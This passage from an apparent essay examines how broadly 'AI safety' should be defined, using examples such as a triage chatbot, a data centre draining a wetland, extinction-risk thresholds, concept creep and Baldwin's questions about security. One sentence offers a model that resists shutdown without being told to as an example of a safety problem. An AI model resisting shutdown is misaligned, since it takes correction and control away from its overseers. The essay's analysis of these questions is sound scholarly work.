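A sceptic might accept these figures but say that the harm comes from power stations, not from AI. Google's figures imply about 125 grams of emissions per kilowatt-hour. Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard*, which estimates the energy use of models that outsiders can't measure directly, assumes by default that the electricity comes from on-site gas generators, which emit 640 grams per kilowatt-hour. With that supply, the same model would emit 0.15 grams for the same Gemini prompt, five times as much.

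The triage chatbot's risk also rose more than tenfold when the nurse left, but the chatbot was still connected to the injuries. AI companies also influence which power stations get built. Because connections to the American grid are slow, developers are building gas plants beside their data centres, and the IEA thinks such plants could supply 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030. Dobbe had this in mind when he complained that the rush to build AI was bringing new investment in fossil fuels. But the sceptic is right that energy ministers and grid operators can do much more about the 640 grams than people who study how models behave.

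The objection from environmental law is strongest where the law caps total emissions. Power stations in the European Union must hold a permit for every tonne they emit, and the number of permits shrinks over time. If a new data centre there increases demand for electricity, permits become more expensive and somebody else emits less. As long as the cap holds, the law already controls the quantity that the climate boundary concerns, without any concept of AI safety.

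But most of the world's emissions are under no such cap, and regulators often have to rely on what companies choose to disclose. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a report on AI's environmental risks, recommends independent checks instead of self-reporting, and a precautionary global framework that treats AI as planetary-scale infrastructure. Better disclosure would be as useful to an environmental agency as to an AI safety institute, so the recommendation doesn't show which should be in charge. A subject can also be covered by existing law and still be a matter of safety. Medical device law covers the triage chatbot, for example, but people still call a missed heart attack a safety problem. The objection is about who should do the work, and it leaves open whether the dry wetland is a harm from AI.

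Some hope that AI will save more energy than it uses. The IEA estimates that known applications, such as tuning industrial processes, could save over 13 exajoules of energy by 2035. That is about 3,600 TWh, nearly four times what data centres are likely to use in 2030. Such savings can count towards a limit on total emissions, because a tonne of carbon dioxide avoided at a steelworks cancels a tonne emitted by a data centre. Ordinary product safety doesn't allow this kind of offset. The maker of a heater that starts fires can't make up for them by giving away smoke alarms.

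Benefits and harms cancel out only within one process. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a scenario in which AI helps farmers clear less land and spill less fertiliser into rivers, while data centres take more water and emit more carbon dioxide. This reduces pressure on two planetary boundaries and increases it on others. Using less fertiliser on one continent doesn't replace the water lost from a wetland on another.

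The savings are also only potential, and the IEA says they depend on removing barriers such as the energy industry's lack of digital skills. Rebound effects, in which greater efficiency makes something cheaper and people use more of it, could reduce the savings further. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons noticed that coal use had risen as steam engines improved.

AI shows a similar pattern. Elsworth and colleagues report that the energy used by a median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold in a year. The IEA says that energy per AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, yet electricity use in AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025. If both figures applied to the same mix of work, the number of tasks would have grown at least fifteenfold. More likely, the mix also shifted toward tasks that use more energy. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) describes people using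 ChatGPT more often and for more kinds of task the longer they have it.

This is consistent with a rebound but doesn't prove one, because people might have wanted AI agents anyway. Testing for one would require knowing how much AI they would have used if it had stayed expensive. The IEA estimates that faster economic growth from AI could raise energy demand in 2035 by 1% to 4%. The possible saving of 13 exajoules is about 3%, which falls within that range, so it is not yet clear whether AI will increase or reduce the world's energy use.

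### Safe for people or safe for the wetland

*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of "planet-centered" AI, treats AI's ecological effects as separate from safety. In its account, safety research studies whether AI does what its makers intend, while planet-centred research would study what happens to the planet when AI does so on a large scale. That division depends on a narrow idea of safety. Habli's definition concerns harm from the use of AI, so it can cover a wetland drying out even when that was planned. Dobbe went further and wanted safety to protect "planetary life-forms" as well as the people who depend on them.

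Most of the science defines ecological safety in terms of human needs. In 2009, planetary boundaries research described a safe space for humanity and used the Holocene as the benchmark because its conditions suited farming, although life on Earth had survived much hotter and colder periods. In 2023, Rockström and colleagues broadened the definition to include other species. Their "safe" limits keep the planet stable enough to support people and all other living things, and separate "just" limits minimise significant harm to people.

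The just limit for warming, which protects only people, is stricter than the safe limit. The safe limit is 1.5 °C, above which the chance of setting off abrupt changes such as the collapse of an ice sheet becomes high. The just limit is 1 °C, because beyond that point too many people are exposed to serious harm. The world had reached 1.2 °C when the paper came out. *Diagnosing earth's tipping points* explains that the just limit is also stricter for air pollution, because the planet may tolerate more of it than human lungs can.

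Suppose nobody drinks from the wetland, fishes in it or visits it, but it is the only home of a small brown snail. If safety means safety for people, the data centre can drain the wetland and still count as safe. Even if the town depended on the wetland, the company could pipe in water from elsewhere, and draining it would again count as safe. Rockström and colleagues include justice between species among their criteria and reject the idea that humans are a special case. Yet they define harm as harm to people, and in many cases they rely on a stable planet to protect other species, though the planet could easily remain stable without this snail.

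Counting animals as victims needs only a small change to the definition of harm, because a heron that starves has suffered a setback in much the way a person would. Counting the wetland itself is harder, because it feels nothing and changes even when no data centre affects it. Over a few centuries, silt may turn it into a meadow with different plants and no snails. Ecologists can measure how fast that happens, but to call it damage they need a reason to prefer the wetland to the meadow. The electoral roll raised the same problem, although voters could argue about it.

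Acceptable risk is also harder to determine for an ecosystem, which can't accept or refuse a risk itself. One answer is to appoint people to act for it, as New Zealand did in 2017 when its parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person with two guardians, one nominated by the government and one by the Māori tribes of the river. Guardians like these could object to a data centre's water use even if no human was worse off. They would still be using human judgement, but their job would be to judge what was tolerable for the river.

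## One broad definition or several narrow ones

People use "AI safety" in too many ways for a survey of usage to settle whether the term covers a dried-out wetland or a weakened council. Harding and Kirk-Giannini therefore ask which concept of AI safety it would be best to have. This method, which philosophers call conceptual engineering, treats concepts as tools that people can assess and improve.

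Their own proposal, the Safety Conception, counts a research project as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. This defines a field of research, whereas ISO/IEC's definition applies to products. The Safety Conception sets no level of acceptable risk, so two researchers in the field could disagree about whether the triage chatbot is safe.

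Many AI safety researchers would probably accept this definition if asked, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that they often work with a narrower concept in practice. On the Catastrophic Conception, AI safety deals only or mainly with catastrophic harm from future systems. On the Engineering Conception, it is a branch of safety engineering, and a project counts as AI safety if it uses that discipline's methods. *Whose Safety?* classed only 1.3% of AI safety papers as work on catastrophic risk, so the Catastrophic Conception doesn't fit the published research very well. However, the field's leading organisations often describe their purpose in those terms.

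Harding and Kirk-Giannini use two criteria to choose between the three concepts of AI safety. The concept should explain why typical AI safety projects belong to one field, and using it should help to reduce the harm that AI causes. They claim that a definition affects the amount of harm indirectly, through research priorities and the choice of experts.

### Whether a narrower boundary is arbitrary

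A concept that unifies the field has to explain what a philosopher who asks whether intelligent agents tend to seek power has in common with an engineer who writes software to flag unusual inputs. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that both are trying to prevent harm from AI.

They argue that the Catastrophic Conception does worse because most technical AI safety work consists of experiments on existing models, using much the same techniques whatever the harm. A language model produces both hate speech and instructions for making bombs because it learned from text containing both. Some catastrophes that researchers predict, such as people permanently losing political power, are larger versions of harms that other researchers already study.

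The Engineering Conception also leaves out typical AI safety work. Engineering methods won't answer the philosopher's question about power-seeking, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini think that proposals to license models based on the computing power used to train them fall outside engineering too. The licensing example is weak because Leveson's hazard analysis treats laws, managers and contracts as parts of the system, so its diagram of who controls whom could include a licensing rule. The Engineering Conception therefore excludes less than they suggest, though it still excludes the philosopher's question.

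They conclude from these two cases that no narrower concept could unify the field better, because any narrower concept would include some work and exclude similar work. A wider concept would include projects that have nothing to do with preventing harm.

But a boundary with similar work on both sides isn't necessarily arbitrary. Cancer researchers and embryologists both study how cells divide, and often benefit from each other's discoveries, yet few people would call the boundary between their fields a mistake. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves allow that one piece of work can belong to several disciplines. So a defender of the Catastrophic Conception could say that research on unusual inputs belongs to machine learning in general, and also to AI safety when it bears on catastrophe.

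The Safety Conception also separates similar work. Suppose a hospital replaces its triage chatbot with a printed flow chart that misses the same 2% of emergencies. The patients, the injuries and the remedy (putting a nurse on duty) are the same, but research on the flow chart falls outside the field. One possible defence of that boundary is that AI raises special problems, such as behaviour that nobody designed. People who study catastrophe defend their own boundary in a similar way.

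Harding and Kirk-Giannini also criticize the Catastrophic Conception as gatekeeping. Under it, two teams could run nearly the same experiment on a current model, and only the team that connected its results to future catastrophes would count as doing AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's own definition has a milder version of this problem because it depends on a project's aims. If one team makes a chatbot more accurate to protect patients and another does it to win customers, only the first would count as doing AI safety. *Unsafe at any AUC* warns that people easily confuse better performance with better safety, and a test based on aims gives companies a reason to present performance improvements as safety improvements.

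The argument from unity is a good objection to the claim that catastrophe is the only natural boundary for the field, but it doesn't show that this boundary would be arbitrary for people trying to prevent catastrophes.

### What the Safety Conception leaves out

Harding and Kirk-Giannini deny that their definition is so broad as to be trivial. Besides the questions of power and legitimacy that the supplier's secret ranking rule raised, it excludes other kinds of work, which the hospital's chatbot can illustrate:

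- A patient wants to know why the chatbot rated her case as not urgent. If people value such explanations for their own sake, and not as a way to prevent mistakes, then research on providing them isn't safety research.
- A man whose heart attack the chatbot missed wants the hospital to answer for it. This is a matter of justice for someone who has already suffered the harm.
- The council wants an AI tool that helps more residents take part in its meetings. This would create a benefit, not prevent a harm.

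Each exclusion depends on the purpose of the work rather than its topic. Research on liability is included as a way of reducing harm if the threat of a lawsuit makes the supplier more careful, and so is research on explanations if they help nurses catch wrong ratings. The definition still excludes some work, but it covers only part of the research on subjects such as transparency and accountability. Anyone organising a conference on AI safety would therefore find it hard to apply.

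### Whether a broad field would rank work by merit

For the practical half of their argument, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities, each built around one of the concepts.

| Community | How it ranks research projects | Which experts politicians consult |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Scenario | By how much harm from AI they are likely to prevent | Anyone who knows how to prevent harm from AI |
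| Catastrophic Scenario | By how much catastrophic harm from future systems they are likely to prevent | People who know how to prevent such catastrophes |
| Engineering Scenario | By how much harm they are likely to prevent, if their methods are recognisably engineering | Engineers who know how to prevent harm from AI |

They argue that the Safe Scenario would prevent the most harm, because the other communities automatically rank some good projects last. Part of this follows from simple logic, since someone who picks the best project from a full list can't do worse than someone who picks from half of it, as long as both judge the projects correctly.

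That condition is demanding. The Safety Conception only determines which projects belong to the field, while the Safe Scenario also assumes that the field ranks them well. Researchers could adopt the definition and keep choosing projects because they were fashionable, cheap or easy to measure.

An invented example shows how hard the ranking would be. Suppose a funder can afford only one of two projects. A better triage test would save about 400 lives, according to good trial data. Supporters of research on controlling advanced AI estimate that it would cut the chance of human extinction by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, that would save 8,000 lives on average, 20 times as many as the triage test. But nobody can measure such a small change in the chance of something that has never happened. If the true figure is one in 100 million, the research would save 80 lives on average,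 a fifth as many as the test.

A committee would nearly always fund the research on extinction if it trusted estimates of this kind, and the triage test if it wanted evidence. In either case, it could say that it was ranking by merit.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini respond to the worry that work on catastrophe would lose priority in a broad field. They argue that it would lose only its automatic priority, because it will still come first in the Safe Scenario if it prevents more harm than other work. They suspect it doesn't, in which case the Catastrophic Scenario is the less safe of the two.

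This is a good reply for a field that ranks accurately. But they also point out that technical work is much easier to do, and to assess, on systems that already exist. In practice, that would give work on present harms an advantage unrelated to merit. Someone who accepted the Safety Conception could still want a protected budget for catastrophes, just as a government might fund pandemic planning separately so that hospitals don't spend the money on this winter's queues.

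The Catastrophic Scenario could let companies talk about distant catastrophes while resisting rules on today's products. It might also lead the field to ignore people with useful knowledge, such as experts on misinformation who understand how an AI could deceive its users.

Some support for this comes from Andrew Critch, a researcher whose main concern is extinction. In 2020 he gave ten research areas marks out of ten for how much they could help to prevent extinction or anything comparably bad. Accountability scored 8 and fairness 6, although people usually classify both as ethics. Making models robust in unfamiliar conditions, a standard AI safety topic, scored 1. Critch called the scores entirely subjective, but they show that someone with a narrow goal can want help from a wide range of people.

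Harding and Kirk-Giannini want researchers who study social harms and those who study catastrophic harms to publish in the same places, and AI companies to stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. Those could be good ideas even if the argument about definitions fails.

### Concept creep and where it starts

Supporters of a broad definition tend to present it as a correction. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, describe the widening more neutrally as "concept creep", the psychologist Nick Haslam's 2016 term for the gradual expansion of ideas connected with harm. In the 1970s, for example, "bullying" meant deliberate, repeated aggression among children, aimed at someone weaker. Horizontal creep extended the word to new kinds of case, such as aggression between adults in offices and aggression online. Vertical creep extended it to milder cases,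 such as a single act not meant to hurt.

Fearnley and Habli use the engineers' definition of safety, freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to health, property or the environment, as their starting point for measuring creep. They choose it because many researchers see AI safety as an extension of safety engineering, industrial standards already rely on it, and its meaning is fairly clear. They find horizontal creep towards systemic injustice and existential risk, and vertical creep towards milder psychological harms, such as anxiety that a chatbot might cause.

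They think technology drove much of this widening. Engineers who wrote control software for nuclear power stations didn't need a concept of safety that covered friendship, because a lonely teenager can't make friends with that software. Habli had contributed to the widening himself by including threats to democratic institutions in his 2024 discussion of AI safety.

Engineers already counted damage to the environment as a safety harm, so including ecosystems such as wetlands doesn't broaden their definition, but including democratic institutions such as parliaments would broaden it.

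Extinction is harder to classify. Killing everyone is surely harm to human health, so one could call it an old kind of harm on a new scale. Fearnley and Habli count existential risk as a new kind of harm because it also includes the loss of human agency and of humanity's ability to create value and meaning. That is a good reason to treat disempowerment as new, but a weaker reason to treat extinction as new.

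Other starting points give different results. Harding and Kirk-Giannini write that the Catastrophic Conception is as old as the phrase "AI safety", and *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* also begins the field's history with existential risk. Alondra Nelson, who led the White House's work on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, begins it with academics and company "trust and safety" teams who dealt with many kinds of harm. Some entries in this table are debatable.

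| Case | Starting from safety engineering | Starting from catastrophe | Starting from Nelson's broad sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| A superintelligence kills everyone | New kind of harm, according to Fearnley and Habli | Original meaning | Unclear |
| The triage chatbot misses a heart attack | Original meaning | Milder harm | Original meaning |
| A bank's model discriminates against Black applicants | New kind of harm | New kind of harm | Original meaning |
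| A chatbot leaves a user anxious | Milder harm | Much milder harm | Probably original meaning |

What counts as creep therefore depends on the starting point. Whether creep is bad is a separate question, and Fearnley and Habli decline to say whether the widening is progress or regress.

A broader concept of AI safety encourages people who assess risks to consider how different harms interact. It also pushes developers who write safety cases to state which harms they have considered and for whom the remaining risk is acceptable. These details are useful, but they are needed partly because readers can no longer learn much from the word "safe" alone.

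A broad definition of AI safety overloads the discipline and creates factions that question each other's place in it. Its blurred boundaries can also help companies pass off a more capable model as a safer one. Fearnley and Habli warn that treating everything as a safety issue could make the concept meaningless in practice, but that sticking to the traditional list of harms could miss serious ones. They advise everyone to state which concept they are using. A government still has to choose one when it names an institute or defines its remit.

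### The case for separate names

To illustrate the conflict, Fearnley and Habli quote John Tasioulas, a legal philosopher at Oxford, who said that the Bletchley Declaration had stretched "safety" beyond catastrophe and threats to life and limb to include human rights, the United Nations' development goals and "pretty much all values under the sun".

His full comment, in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes* (2023), is more mixed than this apparent plea for a narrow definition. He hoped the stretching was a tacit admission that the focus on existential risk had been too restrictive. He also wondered whether politicians had simply wanted a neutral idea that rival factions could unite around. On the same page, his colleague Brent Mittelstadt complained that the summit had defined safety too narrowly, around long-term existential risks, cybersecurity and terrorism.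 Both could be right, since the declaration was broad and the summit's agenda was narrow.

In *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (2024), Reed Albergotti, a technology editor at the news site Semafor, argues that no single agency or profession could deal with every effect of AI. He compares AI safety with the work of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the American agency that protects people from physical harm at work. He asks readers to imagine that the agency also had to prevent discrimination, retrain workers who lose their jobs, check the safety of every product and cut workplaces' carbon emissions.

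The comparison shows that one agency shouldn't do everything, but it doesn't show that one word can't cover everything. "Public health" covers vaccines, sewers and smoking, even though governments divide up the work. On the other hand, the United States has separate agencies for workplace discrimination, dangerous products and pollution, and the lack of a single word for what they do doesn't seem to be a problem.

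Albergotti also makes a political argument. Almost everyone wants to stop terrorists from making biological weapons, but Americans disagree bitterly about how ethnically diverse the people in AI-generated pictures should be. If both topics count as "AI safety", the dispute over pictures could damage efforts to stop the weapons. Nelson answers that many of the broader concerns, such as fraud against older people and young people's mental health, have support from both parties.

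Eliezer Yudkowsky told Albergotti that preventing AI from killing everyone and getting banks' AI to make fair loans are different problems that need different names. The best reason for separate names may be that people who work on extinction risk mean something different by "safe enough".

*What does it mean for an AGI to be 'safe'?* (So8res, 2022), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives an extreme example. So8res is the username of Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with extinction. Following Yudkowsky, the post calls an artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI as capable as people in every area, "safe" if the chance that its release kills over a billion people is at most 50%. An AGI could therefore meet this definition with an expected death toll of over 500 million.

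So8res doesn't think such a result would be good. So8res argues that, with current techniques, an AGI would almost certainly kill everyone, so the hard part is getting the risk down to a half. Anyone who could do that could probably reduce it much further. So8res compares this to a probabilistic electronic circuit that gives the right answer 51% of the time. An engineer who ran it 10,000 times and took the majority answer would be right about 98% of the time. The analogy is only about how hard the engineering is, since nobody could deploy a deadly AGI 10,000 times and use the majority result.

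Critch calculates how strict the standard must be when people take the same risk repeatedly. Suppose they use AI for some operation a million times, and any one failure could end humanity. To be just 55% sure of surviving them all, they need each operation to be about 99.99994% likely to go well, which allows roughly one failure in 1.7 million. The hospital can call its triage chatbot safe even though it misses one emergency in 50, because a nurse may catch the mistake and the supplier can learn from it, whereas nobody would be left to learn from an extinction.

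So a chatbot that misses 2% of emergencies can be safe, an AGI with a 49% chance of killing a billion people can be "safe", and an operation that fails once in a million can be unsafe. Khlaaf complains that definitions of safety in AI may directly contradict how engineers use the word, and So8res's definition is a very clear example. A single broad concept could allow for different thresholds, as ISO/IEC's does by tying tolerable risk to the context. But a strong argument for a separate name is that a member of the public who read that an AGI was "safe", without So8res's explanation, would badly misunderstand the danger.

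Critch proposes the term "AI existential safety" for preventing risks as bad as human extinction or worse. He treats it as an extreme special case of AI safety, which also covers self-driving cars. This would give the narrow field its own name and standards while everyone else keeps the broad term. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* notes that some definitions leave out lesser harms to focus the analysis on specific hazards. That is reasonable as long as readers know about the omission.

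Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that their arguments apply to any separate discipline for existential risk, whatever its name. But a field within AI safety can share conferences, methods and staff with the rest of the discipline, as cancer research does with the rest of biology, so it would keep most of the unity they want.

New names can also broaden in meaning. *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023) stretched "existential" as far as "safety". Kamala Harris, then the American vice president, gave the speech in London the day before she attended the Bletchley summit. She asked whether it isn't "existential" for an old man when he loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm, or for democracy when people can't tell fact from fiction. She wanted AI safety to address "the full spectrum of AI risk", including threats to institutions.

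So8res prefers "alignment" to "safety" but notes that the meaning of "alignment" is shifting too. Even when "safety" means safety from catastrophe, its scope can widen. Wang, for example, describes how controls on the supply of advanced computer chips become a safety issue in the rivalry between the United States and China.

### Who changed the meaning

Nelson cites Harris's speech in her reply to Albergotti. She says that academics first worked out what safe algorithmic systems would require, that company teams built on their work, and that both groups always used a broad definition. According to her, Britain's AI Safety Institute tried to narrow the term in 2023, while the United States kept the older meaning. Yudkowsky, by contrast, suspects that researchers who work on bias are trying to broaden every term for the effort to prevent extinction in order to kill the effort itself.

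Each of them has some historical support. Research on unfair and dangerous software was well established before the summit, as Nelson says. But Albergotti reports that until recently, people who studied bias and surveillance saw their fields as entirely separate from AI safety. Amodei and colleagues used the phrase in 2016 to cover both ordinary and extreme accidents, but they set fairness aside. Even if the history clearly favored one of them, that would matter little, because the oldest meaning of a word isn't always the most useful one. "Atom", for example, comes from the Greek for "uncuttable", though atoms can be split.

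In *AI safety on whose terms?*, Lazar and Nelson (2023) make a better argument, which doesn't depend on who came first. They observed that large AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from existing products. They concluded that the technical approach behind this research was inadequate for both current and future dangers, and called for a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies the technology together with the people and institutions around it. Dobbe makes a similar point about systems. This argument is a good reason to bring political scientists and sociologists into research on catastrophe, but doing so doesn't require putting bank loans and biological weapons in the same field.

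### Safety, security and a good name

In *The Conscience Fallacy*, Shubhendra Pal Singhal, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, doubts that AI companies' work on extreme risks should count as safety. The leading companies have frameworks that set thresholds for dangerous abilities and promise safeguards for models that cross them. Singhal argues that these frameworks deliver security rather than safety.

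The argument rests on three differences between safety and security. The standard for safety is how much risk society tolerates, while the standard for security is a policy set by the system's owner. Safety is a property of the whole system, including its users, whereas security protects a boundary, often around one component. Work on safety can pause once the remaining risk is tolerable, but work on security has no natural stopping point because attackers keep adapting. Singhal compares a gun in a locked safe, which is secure, with a society in which people don't shoot each other, which is safe because of its laws, training and norms.

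By these tests, the frameworks look like security. Each company chooses which risks to consider, sets the thresholds and decides whether its own safeguards are good enough. Meta, for example, promises to proceed only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", but Meta judges what is acceptable. Singhal accepts that safeguards on models are necessary and can reduce real risks, but leaves open how well they work.

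The point about who judges risk is convincing, because a company's approval of its own risks doesn't show that society accepts them. But "security" is an odd name for this problem. If a landlord decided for himself how much fire risk his tenants should bear, we would call that bad safety practice.

Engineers more often distinguish safety from security by intention, with safety covering accidents and security covering attacks. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025), for instance, defines AI safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm to individuals, environments or institutions. On that definition, a model that resists shutdown without being told to is a safety problem, whereas Singhal would class most of the safeguards against it as security. The definition also covers accidental damage to a wetland or a parliament, but it excludes a coup because that harm is intended.

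Deepak P (2024), in *AI Safety: Necessary, but insufficient and possibly problematic*, is more worried about the reputation the word "safe" gives a product. Suppose an AI rejects a woman's job application for reasons that closely track her race or sex. The software has no bug and nobody has hacked it. She can't easily complain unless she knows the reason, and the debate about AI safety has paid little attention to making companies explain such decisions. As long as the harm stays hidden, the company can sell the product as "safe AI". An article in The Conversation raised a related concern that the Bletchley summit's safety theme could make AI regulation look like a technical matter for experts and leave out wider democratic debate.

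The Safety Conception readily covers the job application, because discrimination is a harm whether or not anyone notices it. But a broad definition could also make the false reassurance worse. If "safe" comes to mean free from every serious harm, the word becomes more valuable in advertising, and a company that has tested its model only for bomb-making instructions will still want to use it. A narrow definition lets the same company talk about preventing catastrophes while it resists rules on hiring software. Under either definition, customers may think the company has tested for more than it has. The hospital could avoid misleading its patients by making more specific claims, for example that its chatbot misses about 2% of emergencies, that a nurse checks everyone within 20 minutes, and that nobody has yet tested the chatbot for bias.

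## Safe for whom, from what, and how safe

Specific claims about safety help because "safe" is arguably an incomplete word, like "nearby". Nobody can tell whether a chatbot is safe without knowing for whom and from what, just as a hospital can't be called nearby without knowing what it should be near. Two people who disagree about whether an AI system is safe may only have assumed different answers to those questions.

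In *Safe Design* (2006), Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher who writes about risk, gives the example of a bridge. We hold its engineers responsible if it collapses, but traditionally not if people dive off it, throw things at passing boats or commit crimes in its dark corners. Hansson sees a case for holding designers responsible for such uses, because they can often fix problems that no later user could, and a case against, because they can't foresee every use. Developers of general-purpose AI are in much the same position, with far more uses to foresee.

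### Baldwin's seven questions

The most thorough list of these questions comes from a debate about the word "security". After the Cold War, many scholars wanted "national security" to cover the environment, epidemics, crime and human rights as well as military threats. Baldwin (1997), in *The concept of security*, argued that most of them already shared a concept of security and were disagreeing about what governments should protect.

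David Baldwin, a political scientist, took that concept from a 1952 essay by Arnold Wolfers, who described security as the absence of threats to "acquired values", the things people already have and care about. Baldwin changed this to "a low probability of damage to acquired values" to account for threats like earthquakes, since a building code makes a city more secure without making an earthquake less likely. His wording is very close to what engineers mean by safety.

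Baldwin then listed seven questions that a policy on security should answer. The table applies them to three cases from earlier sections: the triage chatbot in the waiting room, the referendum in which millions of voters consult an AI assistant, and the river that supplies a data centre. The answers are illustrative, and other people would answer some of the questions differently.

| Question | Medical chatbot | Election | River basin |
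|---|---|---|---|
| For whom? | Patients in the waiting room | All voters, including those who lose | People in the basin, and perhaps the wetland's animals |
| For which values? | Life and health | The power to decide by voting | Drinking water, harvests and a living wetland |
| From what threats? | The chatbot tells someone with an emergency to wait | Slanted answers, false vote counts | All users together take too much water |
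| How much? | At most 10 lasting injuries a year | No agreed number | Human use changes the monthly flow by less than 20% |
| By what means? | A nurse sees everyone within 20 minutes | Weekly audits of AI assistants, paper ballots | A quota for each user |
| At what cost? | The nurse's wages | The auditors' pay, and some limits on what assistants may say | Smaller harvests and less computing |
| Over what period? | Each year, until the supplier changes the model | From the campaign until the next vote | Every month, for decades |

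For most purposes, Baldwin wanted at least some indication of how much security people are seeking, for whom, for which values and against which threats. The other three questions, about means, cost and time period, become essential when people compare policies.

The difficulty is in the table's "how much" row, where the hospital and the river have a number but the election doesn't. If voters set one, they would do so by voting, which is the procedure at risk.

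Baldwin's phrase "acquired values" also favours people who already have something to lose. If an AI system helps a government keep a minority from ever getting the vote, the minority has not lost a vote it already had. A definition of AI safety built on Baldwin's wording would need another way to count that as a harm, or would have to leave it to the study of justice.

Specifying for whom, from what and how safe doesn't guarantee a useful concept either. Baldwin warned that if security means protecting everything a state values from every threat, it becomes nearly the same as national welfare and no longer helps anyone choose between goals. Answers to the questions about AI safety could be just as broad.

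### The earlier dispute over "security"

In 1990 the political scientist Daniel Deudney argued against treating environmental damage as a matter of national security. He granted that pollution and war both kill people, but pointed out that accidents and old age do too. If everything that makes life worse is a security threat, he argued, then "security threat" just means "something bad". He also thought the two problems differed in kind, because countries attack each other on purpose, whereas pollution is mostly a by-product of ordinary life, often in the country that suffers from it. Armies are secretive and centralised, so they are poorly suited to getting millions of people to change their habits. Appealing to nationalism could even backfire, because it divides countries that need to cooperate.

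Thomas Homer-Dixon and others replied, in effect, that the environment belongs in security studies because shortages of farmland and water can contribute to violence, mostly inside countries. By this argument, a drying river would be a security issue only where people might fight over it. Baldwin's approach supports a more direct reply, that environmental and military security are both forms of security, just as voting power and military power are both forms of power.

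Roland Paris made a similar complaint in 2001 about "human security", which shifts attention from states to people. The United Nations Development Programme had popularised the idea in 1994 with a list of seven areas: economic, food, health, environmental, personal, community and political security. Paris argued that such a broad concept did not help governments set priorities and gave scholars little idea of what to study. The vagueness was useful because it held together a coalition of governments and charities with different aims. He also criticised attempts to shorten the list, because their proponents rarely justified keeping some values and dropping others.

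Defenders responded by looking for a principle for deciding what counts. Gary King and Christopher Murray proposed counting only those parts of well-being that people have been willing to fight over or risk their lives or property for. Taylor Owen suggested in 2004 that any threat should count, whatever its cause, if it was severe enough. Owen's version doesn't need a fixed list of threats, but somebody still has to decide how severe a threat must be to count.

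Paris's complaint applies almost unchanged to AI safety. A government that tells an institute to make AI "safe" for users, voters and rivers has not told it what to do. Baldwin's remarks about the prestige of the word "security" apply too. He noticed that navies wanting frigates and educators wanting scholarships all called their causes matters of national security, because the label implied importance. He objected to definitions that make importance part of the meaning, because they assume in advance what people should decide by comparing security with other goals. "Safety" has some of the same prestige, so a research group that wants funding has a reason to use the word.

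Deudney kept pollution out of national security because nobody intends it, but for safety the lack of intent is mostly a reason to include it, since safety engineers normally deal with unintended harm. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a proposal for Chinese computer scientists and engineers, distinguishes the two by the direction of harm. Safety is about whether a system harms its surroundings, and security is about whether threats in the surroundings damage the system. By that test, a data centre that dries out a wetland is a safety problem.

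His worry about soldiers and secrecy is also less convincing, because "safety" brings to mind inspectors and published standards. The worry applies much better to "AI security", which replaced "AI safety" in the name of the British government's institute.

### Whether "safe" contradicts itself

The concept of safety may be inconsistent as well as incomplete, as Hansson's 2012 article *Safety is an inherently inconsistent concept* claims. Hansson (2006), in *How to define*, had already listed inconsistent concepts separately from vague, value-laden and controversial ones. Anyone who defines an inconsistent concept has to give up part of what people mean by it, whereas a vague one needs a sharper boundary.

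Distinctions that Hansson and his colleagues drew elsewhere suggest how "safe" could be inconsistent. Each of these claims sounds reasonable, but they can't all be true:

1. A safe product can't hurt anyone.
2. Every real product can hurt someone.
3. Some real products are safe.

Engineers reject the first claim, but many other people use "safe" in an absolute sense that allows no risk. Baldwin quotes the American general Jacob Devers on national security: "If we are only half secure, we are not secure at all." *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (2025) warns that rules based on this absolute sense leave developers of self-driving vehicles unsure of their legal position, and could at worst keep the vehicles off the road entirely.

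Everyday speech partly supports the engineers. *The Concepts of Risk, Safety, and Security* (Boholm, Möller and Hansson, 2016) studied how people use these words outside technical writing and found that "safe" often appears in comparative forms. People who call one car safer than another are treating safety as a matter of degree. But they may not mean "low risk" when they tell a child that a dog is safe.

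In 2006 Niklas Möller, Hansson and Martin Peterson argued that safety is more than the opposite of risk, because it also depends on how well we know the risk. Möller's thesis from the same year, *Safety and decision-making*, develops a concept of safety that explicitly includes uncertainty about the risk.

Suppose the hospital can choose between two triage chatbots, each of which missed 2% of emergencies in testing. One supplier tested its chatbot on 100,000 emergencies, so its true miss rate is almost certainly close to 2%. The other supplier used only 100 emergencies, so by the usual statistical methods its chatbot's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%. In the waiting room with a nurse, a 2% rate means 4 lasting injuries a year, well within the board's limit of 10, but a 7% rate would mean 14. The best estimate of the risk is the same for both chatbots, but most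 people would call the well-tested one safer.

The hospital could treat its uncertainty as more probability by averaging the error rates the second chatbot might have, weighting each by how likely it is, and using the result as the chatbot's risk. This works tolerably well when the only doubt is about a number. However, Hansson argues that engineers also have to allow for mistakes in the calculation itself and for kinds of failure that nobody has thought of, and that these have no meaningful probability.

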